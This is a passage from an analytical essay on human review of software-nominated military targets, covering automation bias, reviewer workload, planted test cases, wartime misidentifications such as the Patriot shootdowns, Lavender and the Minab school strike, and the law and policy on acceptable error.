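Reviewers also have less time than the average during busy periods. If half of the nominations arrived within an hour, a lone reviewer would have 80 seconds for each at the strict setting and 37 at the loose one, too little for a full check at either. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that requiring human control can add to the burden on decision-makers under stress, even though relieving that burden was one reason for using the software.

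How much haste raises *h* is uncertain. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies that concentrated on health care, lists workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that affect over-reliance on automated advice. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also associate automation bias with mental load. They found it even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, as many targeting decisions are. But few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing software, found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often people followed wrong alerts or missed errors the software had not flagged.

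How reviewers use their time may matter as much as how much they have. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recorded whether people consulted drug references while prescribing. People with alert software spent a smaller share of their time on the references than people without it. When the software was wrong, fewer people opened the relevant reference than when they had no software. People who spent less time on the references made more errors, both by acting on wrong alerts and by missing problems that had triggered no alert. The researchers did not control how long each person spent on the references, so careful people may have both checked more and made fewer errors.

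Still, the finding suggests that an extra three minutes per nomination will do little good if reviewers spend them waiting. A force that wants reviewers to use the strict setting's 6.7 minutes well could require specific checks, such as opening the earlier footage, and record whether reviewers make them. A minimum waiting time would be easier to enforce but is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets.

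A force could measure how quickly *h* rises as reviewers have less time by giving trained reviewers the same real software errors with one, three and seven minutes for each. Without such a trial, it cannot safely assume that the error rate it measured at the strict setting will stay the same at twice the workload.

### Planted test cases

Airports try to keep screeners alert with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it. A screener who spots the picture learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score is too low has to retrain. A targeting force could do much the same by planting known false nominations among the real ones.

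This is a way to make mistakes less rare without adding real ones. Becker and colleagues tested the principle on 102 students who looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In each block, 25 of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, whether the tests came in one group or were scattered throughout. The students did not report significantly more Ts that weren't there. Later experiments suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

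The improvement depended on how closely the tests matched the real targets. When students looked for both Ts and Os, frequent tests with one letter did little to help them find the other. Similarly, test cases showing tractors would probably not prepare a reviewer to spot the rare school bus. The best test cases would be recent mistakes by the same software, and staff would have to replace them whenever an update, a new season or a new region changed the kinds of mistakes the software made.

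Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms. A reviewer looking for the software's mistakes raises a false alarm by refusing a correct nomination, so planted cases could lower *t* along with *h*. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

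In the targeting example, adding 70 planted mistakes to the strict setting's 90 nominations would mean that half of what the reviewer sees is wrong, as at the loose setting. If the reviewer reacted to them as to real mistakes, *h* would fall from 16 to 7 percent and *t* from 97 to 93 percent. The force would attack about 74 targets instead of 78, and 0.7 non-targets instead of 1.6. That is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a mistaken engagement is more than about four times as bad as a correct one is good. Anyone who puts the ratio at ten should prefer planted mistakes to a looser threshold, which at that ratio does more harm than good. If planted mistakes lowered *h* without lowering *t*, as Becker's results suggest they might, they would be worth using at much lower ratios too.

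However, the reviewer would then have 160 items and only 3.8 minutes for each, little more than at the loose setting. Having a second person review all 90 real nominations would take about as much work. Planting 20 cases may be a better compromise, since it would leave 5.5 minutes per item and 27 percent of the items would be wrong.

Planted tests are more dangerous with weapons than at airports, where a screener who misses a planted gun only lets a harmless bag through. A reviewer who approves a planted truck has authorised an attack, and if the picture shows a real truck at its current position, only the software that intercepts the approval protects the driver. Old recordings with no live coordinates would be much safer, but if reviewers could recognise them from the date, the weather or the image quality, they would take extra care only with the tests.

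Planted cases suit a headquarters that works through a list of targets over several hours. A ship's crew with a minute to stop an incoming missile has no time for a fake one, so they would have to practise on simulated tracks between attacks, when they know the tracks are not real.

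## What happened when people reviewed machine-identified targets in war

Investigators of wartime errors usually start from a disaster, so they can't count approvals and refusals as experimenters do, but they can show how reviewers worked under real pressure. For each attack, it helps to know what the software reported, what other evidence the reviewers had, how long they had to decide, and whether they stopped the mistake, let it through or caused it. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and governments dispute some of it.

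### Two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles

The Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, uses software to classify the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and a person fires. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

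The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's. The battery's crew queried the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and received no reply. A board of inquiry for Britain's Ministry of Defence later concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to information about air traffic in the wider area.

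The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm the software's classification, but a friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment would not reply either.

The second was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes that a Patriot crew's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several radars were interfering with one another. The crew had their launchers on standby, which prevented automatic firing. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so they could respond in time. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, and the missiles hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant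 Nathan White. The investigation by US Central Command, which ran the war, found instead that Patriot had initially mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile.

A person approved the attack on the Tornado, but if Scharre's account is right, nobody separately decided to attack the F/A-18. The order to get ready had removed the need for approval, so the crew could only veto the attack, and they had no time to do that.

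The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, it blamed human and technical failures, including operating methods, displays and software that did not suit the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, and critics said crews practised fixed drills instead of judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it.

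The board's figures also show how unfavourable the base rate was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. Even if only one friendly flight in 100 failed to answer an IFF query, those flights would have outnumbered missiles by about 46 to 1. Two of the 11 objects that Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of engagements were mistaken, yet the batteries shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt the software when it reported a missile, even if it classified almost every aircraft correctly.

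### Different habits with similar equipment

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, has almost the same range of modes as Patriot, from manual identification to firing without human input, but the Navy relies more on its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even in an automatic mode. According to a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, IFF equipment may malfunction, and crews should send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that does not reply. A pilot who can see the contact has evidence that radar does not provide.

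This check takes time. Under the same manual, crews who are short of time and can't get the right reply must assume the contact is an enemy. A ship's crew with only a minute might therefore make the same decision as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training and rules can make automation bias more or less likely. That is plausible, since the two services' equipment is so similar. However, the comparison doesn't show that Navy crews have a lower false-approval rate (*h*), because nobody has published how many false tracks either service's crews refused, and because ships and land batteries monitor different traffic.

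### When the crew was wrong and the data were right

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The system's data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

Aegis's data indicated a civilian aircraft, but the crew still had to interpret the code and assign the track an identity, so Kahn and colleagues are imprecise when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The Navy's investigation found that one operator had also picked up a military code. He had probably left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport the airliner had taken off from, and so read a reply from another aircraft there. The main displays did not make it easy to see whether a track was climbing, so operators had to compare successive altitude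 readings.

The crew had about seven minutes from the airliner's takeoff to the missile launch, far longer than the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. But they had reason to expect a hostile aircraft, because their ship was fighting Iranian boats, they had received an intelligence warning of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby American frigate, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft harmless, but his judgment didn't affect the cruiser's decision.

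The arithmetic so far has counted only mistakes that begin with a false nomination. If people can also attack objects that the software did not nominate, there is a second source of mistakes:

mistaken engagements = *h* × false nominations + *g* × other non-targets

Here *g* is the share of non-targets that people attack even though the software did not nominate them. At the loose setting in the earlier example, the software does not nominate 9,801 of the non-targets. If *g* were only 0.1 percent, people would add about 10 mistaken attacks to the 10 that come from approved nominations.

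A reviewer who can only approve or refuse nominations can't make this kind of mistake, so a force that wants to use review to justify a looser threshold has to say whether its reviewers can also attack other objects. If they can, measuring *h* alone would miss some of the errors the reviewers introduce.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations of hasty review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was a man.

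According to these sources, the military began to use the list widely after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. The other 10 percent is the share of names that were wrong, not the false-positive rate. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. In a population of about 2.2 million, that would be a false-positive rate of about 0.17 percent.

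The 10 percent describes the list before anyone reviewed it, so it isn't an estimate of *h* either. If the sources described the review correctly, *h* was probably very high. Checking a person's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

The sample also tested whether people belonged to an armed group, which may not settle whether they were legitimate targets. The sources said the score needed to mark someone changed during the war, so more than 10 percent of the names could have been wrong when the required score was lower.

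Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten people could finish in less than three eight-hour days. At five minutes per name, the same ten people would need almost 39 days. A force that wants thousands of new targets within days can't give each one even a modest check unless it has many more reviewers.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, again citing unnamed sources, that the military had relaxed its requirement that human-gathered intelligence support a Lavender prediction. That report contradicts the military's denial that it used AI to make such predictions, but it also suggests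 that reviewers were supposed to do more than check a person's sex.

These accounts could all be partly true if practice varied between units or over time. Both sides agree that analysts used a system that combined intelligence about individuals. The figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent remain allegations, and neither the military nor the journalists have published the records that could confirm them.

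### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that eight munitions experts had reviewed footage of a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school, and that neither Iran nor Israel has such missiles. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said some personnel knew within hours that US forces had hit the school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

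People made the original misidentification. US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier, when it was part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, but nobody corrected the classification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), citing the New York Times, says Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

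The officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff then entered the site and other possible targets into the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and coordinate attacks. The school site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The officials describe a recommendation that came through Maven, but not how much of it the software produced. No public evidence shows that software examined images of the school and identified it as military. Maven may only have ranked a site that people had already misidentified, or staff may have done the ranking with its help. A former CIA director quoted in NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026) said he believed that a human had made the decision with help from AI, but his opinion doesn't establish what the software recommended.

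Several pieces of evidence could have corrected the mistake. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that did not connect to the official target database. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating that database. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the schoolyard, according to Antena 3's *CNN: Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of a CNN report. A reviewer who checked only the target database would have seen the original error.

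The targeting system also flagged some Iranian target records as out of date and in need of review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarises the same CNN report. CNN's three unnamed sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the sources said this contributed directly to the attack on the school. Antena 3 adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the target list. Analysts had prioritised updating records for mobile targets and those that seemed most dangerous to US forces, and left fixed sites such as this one until later.

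The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times instead emphasised overreliance on AI. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that looks for such flaws and has already found some.

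If both accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for a warning it did not give, while commanders overrode warnings from the database. Reminding people to be sceptical of AI would therefore address only the first problem, because the commanders needed to take the software's warnings more seriously.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They had prepared the target list beforehand, so this rate does not show how long they spent reviewing each target, and no public source gives the time anyone spent on the school. The officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing proposed target lists from hours to several minutes, and that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets.

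The Pentagon had cut most of its staff working to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. If checking what surrounds a target takes half an hour, one person would need 500 hours to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need 50 hours each. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site, as such reviews were routine but not mandatory. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

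In September 2026 a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council gave a partly different account. It concluded that US forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had recklessly failed to verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Intelligence about a commander's whereabouts would normally be recent, whereas the other accounts concern an old record of a fixed site. Both could have contributed, but no public account explains how they are related.

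According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also found that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base. The US State Department rejected the mission's findings. The Pentagon's report could resolve some of these differences, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said in October that officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest.

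Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182, and nobody has published a final count. Straight Arrow News cites Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children, and an Iranian state media report of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, which adds up to 182. Gulf News says Iranian state media reported 168 deaths in total, so one of the two outlets may have confused the number of children with the total. In March, Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths, according to Human Rights Watch. The Los Angeles Times says more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children.

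### How often people misidentify targets on their own

People also misidentify targets without any software. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. In a third, a helicopter crew who thought they were preventing an attack struck a convoy carrying women and children.

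CNA's figure is a reason not to assume that a person will recognise a civilian when software does not, but it doesn't measure how often people misidentify targets. Suppose one force makes 1,000 attacks and kills 10 civilians by misidentifying them and another 10 as bystanders. A second force also makes 1,000 attacks, but kills 100 civilians in each way. Misidentification accounts for half the deaths in both cases, although the second force makes the mistake ten times as often. The figure therefore can't show whether people were better or worse than Lavender at identifying targets, even if Lavender's alleged error rate of 10 percent is correct.

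It also does not provide *h*, because most of these people were not reviewing targets that software had nominated. They had often found the supposed target themselves, perhaps during a firefight, so their errors are closer to those of the Vincennes crew.

The human error rate also depends on how a force prepares. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned operations with more care for the risks to civilians. For example, it studied an area's normal civilian activity, or pattern of life, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. CNA found that the changes appeared to reduce civilian casualties without making missions less effective, and it recommends human control throughout targeting, not only at the final decision. In Minab, checking the old record months earlier might have helped more than adding another person at the moment of launch.

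More time to review a target does not guarantee a correct judgment. In August 2021, US forces followed a car through Kabul by drone for about eight hours before they attacked it and killed ten civilians. The crews and analysts saw much of the driver's day but interpreted it on the assumption that he was a terrorist.

### The refusals that nobody records

The table sets the five cases side by side. The Gaza row describes allegations, and the F/A-18 row follows Scharre's account.

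| Case | Software's output | Other evidence | Time | Effect of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile | No IFF reply, little contact with other units | About a minute | Let the error through |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Missile that did not exist | Little beyond radar | Too short for a veto | No review of the launch itself |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Correct altitude and civilian code | A misread IFF code, warnings of attack | About seven minutes | Caused the error |
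| Lavender, from 2023 | People marked as militants, 10% wrongly | Disputed | About 20 seconds each | Let most errors through |
| Minab, 2026 | Recommended site that people had misclassified | Satellite images, an analyst's note, warnings of old data | Unknown, but staff were rushed | Let the error through |

Nobody stopped the mistake in any of these cases, but they don't show that review rarely works, because investigations usually begin after an attack on the wrong object. If a Patriot crew correctly refuses to fire at a friendly aircraft, there is nothing to investigate. Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe a Soviet warning of incoming missiles became famous, but more ordinary refusals seldom leave a public record.

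This is a problem of selection, and it makes *h* impossible to calculate from these cases. If *A* is the number of false nominations that reviewers approved and *R* the number they refused, then:

*h* = *A*/(*A* + *R*)

If *R* is missing, the record contains only false nominations that somebody approved, so *h* seems to be 100 percent. Suppose a force's reviewers approved two false nominations during a war. If they refused eight others, *h* was 20 percent, which is too high for the loose setting in the earlier example. If they refused 198 others, *h* was 1 percent, and the case for that setting would be much stronger. The public record would show the same two mistaken attacks in both cases.

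*A* may also be incomplete. The attack on Minab became known partly because it killed so many children. A missile that hit an empty warehouse after the same kind of database error might attract no attention, and a force that wrongly killed a man on a remote road might count him as a combatant. Missing approvals make *h* look lower than it is and missing refusals make it look higher, but nobody knows which gap is larger.

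Even if the force kept a record of every refusal, it would still need to find out what the refused objects were. A reviewer who refuses to approve a truck as a target may have saved a farmer or let a military vehicle escape. If the truck drives away and nobody identifies it later, the force can't count the refusal towards either *h* or the true-approval rate.

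## How much error law and policy permit, and whether approval changes it

A force with complete records could work out how often it attacks the wrong objects, but the law of war sets no permitted rate to compare that with. The law regulates how people must check a target and what they must reasonably believe before they attack, so human approval matters legally only if it improves the check or makes the belief more reasonable.

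### Doubt and verification

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under its principle of distinction, forces may attack combatants and military objects, but not civilian property or civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

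Some states do not fully accept these rules. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol. Britain ratified it with a statement that the presumption about people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains. The Pentagon's law of war manual once stated that customary law contained no such presumption, but since a 2023 revision it has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

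A mistaken attack can be lawful under these rules if the mistake was reasonable. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. The rules do not allow a force a set number of mistakes.

National rules sometimes use words that sound like probabilities to describe how certain an attacker must be. American rules of engagement for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. A 2013 White House policy on strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the intended target was present, but neither document gave a percentage.

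Weapons treaties can limit error rates. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states are also discussing autonomous weapons, has a 1996 protocol that covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A similar rule for recognition software would also have to specify the test conditions, because a false-positive rate depends on the scene, whereas a mine's timer works much the same in any field.

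Suppose, purely for illustration, that "reasonable certainty" meant 90 percent. The share of approved nominations that are right is:

*t* × correct nominations / (*t* × correct nominations + *h* × false nominations)

The table applies this to the two thresholds in the earlier example. Loosening the threshold adds 15 correct nominations and about 89 false ones, which the last column shows separately.

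| Reviewer | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Only the added nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 49% | 14% |
| Like Holbrook's students (*h* 66%, *t* 91%) | 92% | 57% | 19% |
| Like the West Point cadets (*h* 31%, *t* 88%) | 96% | 73% | 32% |
| As in the original example (*h* 10%, *t* 95%) | 99% | 90% | 62% |

With the best of these reviewers, approvals at the loose setting just reach 90 percent correct overall. But the legal duties apply to each target, and nearly four in ten of the approvals that loosening adds are wrong. A commander who knew that could hardly say there was no doubt about those targets. For 90 percent of the added approvals to be correct, the reviewer would have to reject more than 98 percent of the false nominations that loosening adds.

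This test can be stricter than the earlier comparison of harms and benefits, in which a valuable enough target could justify weak evidence. Under Article 50, the value of destroying a military truck does not remove doubt about whether the driver is a farmer. In practice the two tests may differ less, because military considerations affect which checks are feasible, and some lawyers would accept more uncertainty when soldiers are in immediate danger.

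### An approval with nothing to check

Suppose software draws a box around a truck, and a reviewer has 20 seconds to decide whether to approve an attack, using only the image that the software has already analysed. Her approval adds almost nothing to the verification that Article 57 requires. The attack may still be lawful if someone else verified the target, such as a patrol that watched the truck unload ammunition an hour earlier, but her approval cannot make up for missing verification.

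The reviewer does not have to see the target herself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 1987 commentary on the protocol, accepts that people who order attacks rely on information from others, but says they must call for more if there is even slight doubt. A reviewer cannot perform this legal duty if the force gives her no way to ask for more information.

Whether better verification was feasible depends partly on who set the time limit. A ship's crew has a minute to identify an incoming missile because of the missile's speed, but a headquarters that allows 20 seconds for each name on a list has usually chosen that pace. If the force holds last week's footage of the truck but has not given the reviewer access to it, checking it may be impossible for her but feasible for the force. Similarly, the analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the target database.

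A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal's prosecutor said commanders had to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. It called this duty high but not absolute. It recommended no charges over the bombing of the Chinese embassy, because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and another agency had given their senior leaders wrong information. The people who approved the attack could therefore be blameless even though their approval had not caught the error.

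The same reasoning applies to the threshold. A strict threshold provides some of the verification because it keeps weak candidates off the list. A force that loosens it has to verify more by other means, and a reviewer's approval is not enough if she has the same evidence as before and half the time for each nomination.

### Judging review by what it prevents

CNA argues that safeguards should be judged by whether they reduce mistaken attacks. In a 2018 study, it criticises the belief that human control over the trigger will solve the problem, since people already had that control when US forces misidentified civilians in Afghanistan. US forces also misidentified each other, and friendly fire accounted for 17 percent of US casualties in major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

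CNA also warns against treating following rules as the same thing as success. It cites a study of early self-driving cars, which crashed five times as often as ordinary cars even though they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate other people's bad driving. A reviewer could likewise complete every required step and still approve most of the software's mistakes.

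On this view, a force may loosen the threshold because it has a reviewer, provided that the combination does less harm than the alternatives. One alternative is to have the reviewer start earlier and learn which vehicles use a road every day, so that fewer farm trucks reach the list. A force might even remove the reviewer if she rejected correct and false nominations at the same rate.

An official can claim good outcomes without knowing *h* or the number of mistaken engagements, and the wartime record contains neither figure. CNA calls compliance with humanitarian law necessary but not sufficient, so a force cannot use CNA's position to justify dropping feasible checks in exchange for better average outcomes.

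### A judgment for every target

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people must not delegate the authority to start using lethal force to a machine without a human judging whether the killing is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". A low error rate across a list of targets does not meet this requirement, because a human must still judge the case of each person on the list.

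A puzzle from legal philosophy shows the appeal of this view. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one spectator probably had not paid, yet it seems wrong for a court to hold him liable on that figure alone. A reviewer who approves the attack on the truck because 90 percent of the list's entries are usually right would be treating the driver the same way. Unlike a court, soldiers do not have to show that an enemy has done something wrong before they kill him, but they do have to establish that he is an enemy.

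If humans owe a judgment to each person the software flags as a target, engineers can't use the reviewer's approval to excuse careless software or accept more errors. Loosening the threshold for flagging targets also makes more people depend on the reviewer being right, and leaves her less time to judge each case.

The strict version of the argument would rule out firing artillery at enemy positions without considering each soldier there, which armies have long done and few people think is always unlawful. It would also favour a reviewed system that killed ten farmers over an unreviewed one that killed one, though nine of those ten would have good reason to object to that choice. The argument is more convincing as a demand for real judgment in addition to accuracy than as a reason to disregard accuracy.

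### Control that depends on the weapon

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini try to avoid a single rule for every weapon. They give the human controller three jobs: to prevent the weapon's errors from causing unlawful attacks, to be someone the law can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. By default, they require control at the strict end of a scale devised by roboticist Noel Sharkey, where a person deliberates about targets before any attack. Approving a target that software has selected is a weaker form of control, and vetoing one is weaker still. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, such as defences against incoming missiles.

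Under the model, having a reviewer is little reason to loosen a threshold. The reviewer's first job is to act as a fail-safe, protecting people from the errors that remain after the engineers have done their work. If the engineers count on her refusals when they set the threshold, her review no longer adds that protection.

The likely exceptions also weaken the argument that human review justifies more false positives. Missile defence at sea can tolerate a low threshold for identifying targets because failing to identify a missile is so dangerous and harmless objects are so rare, but the same facts make it reasonable to relax human control. A town full of civilian vehicles needs both a strict threshold and careful review. A force should therefore often expect to tighten both together, whereas the argument treats review as a substitute for a strict threshold.

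This seems the most practical of the three positions, but a default of human control does not ensure that the person can detect errors. A treaty that adopted this default would still need something like CNA's test of results.

### Who answers for an approved mistake

If the truck turns out to be the farmer's, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They protect the technology by taking the blame for a system they had little control over. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although reliance on automation had left them with little practice for that emergency.

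Misplaced blame can also affect the threshold, because officials who can attribute mistakes to the reviewer face fewer consequences for loosening it. They may then act as if a mistaken engagement were less harmful than it is.

Criminal liability is less certain than public blame. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines an operator who authorises an attack on a civilian car that a drone has identified as a military vehicle. Whether the operator is liable depends on the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove.

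| State of mind required | Where it applies | Reviewer who honestly trusted the software |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | International Criminal Court | Probably not guilty, even if the mistake was unreasonable |
| Recklessness | Yugoslavia tribunal's cases on attacks against civilians | Guilty only if she foresaw a possible error and accepted the risk |
| Negligence | National law, if a state adopts this standard | Possibly guilty if she took less care than a reasonable person would |

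An unreasonable mistake can still count against a reviewer at the International Criminal Court, because judges may infer that she did not honestly believe what she claims. But a reviewer with real automation bias usually did believe it. The recklessness standard also has the odd effect of making a reviewer easier to convict if her trainers warned her about the software's errors.

If automation bias means that the reviewer committed no crime, her commander may not be liable either. Coco explains that, on the usual view of command responsibility, commanders are liable only if their subordinates committed crimes. The state can still be responsible under Article 91 of the protocol, which makes a party to a conflict answerable for violations by its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable for compensation.

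Defenders of human approval can reply that the reviewer is free to refuse. If she can't tell whether the truck is military, the rule on doubt requires her to refuse, and approving anyway is her own failure. This argument is good when she knows how little she has seen, but weaker when a misleading image looks clear, because she may then be as confident as the Australian trainees were in their mistakes.

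It also assumes that she is free to refuse. A conscientious reviewer with no independent evidence might refuse all 194 nominations on the loose list, and her superiors would probably replace her. The duty to refuse is fair only if she can delay an attack, request more evidence and reject many nominations in a row without damaging her career. Much of the responsibility for an approved error therefore belongs to whoever decided what evidence she could see and how long she had to review it.

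Coco suggests requiring operators to explain why they approved a target, and asks legislators to consider offences based on negligence, or even strict liability, with lower sentences than for deliberate crimes. Some experiments found less automation bias when people had to answer for their decisions, though the evidence is mixed. Punishing only wrong approvals could also make reviewers reject more nominations, whether right or wrong. If fear of prosecution cut the cadets' *h* from 31 to 20 percent and their *t* from 88 to 57 percent, *h*/*t* would stay at 0.35. The force would attack fewer farmers and fewer real targets, but an approval would be no better evidence that a nomination was right.

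### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 contains no numerical error rate. The Department of Defense requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but says this does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking. The directive also makes an official responsible for research priorities that include setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it sets no thresholds itself.

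Human approval changes which review procedure applies. Most new autonomous weapons need permission from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defences against objects such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review. But a developer who adds a human approver can avoid the senior officials' check on risks to non-targets without showing that the approver catches mistakes.

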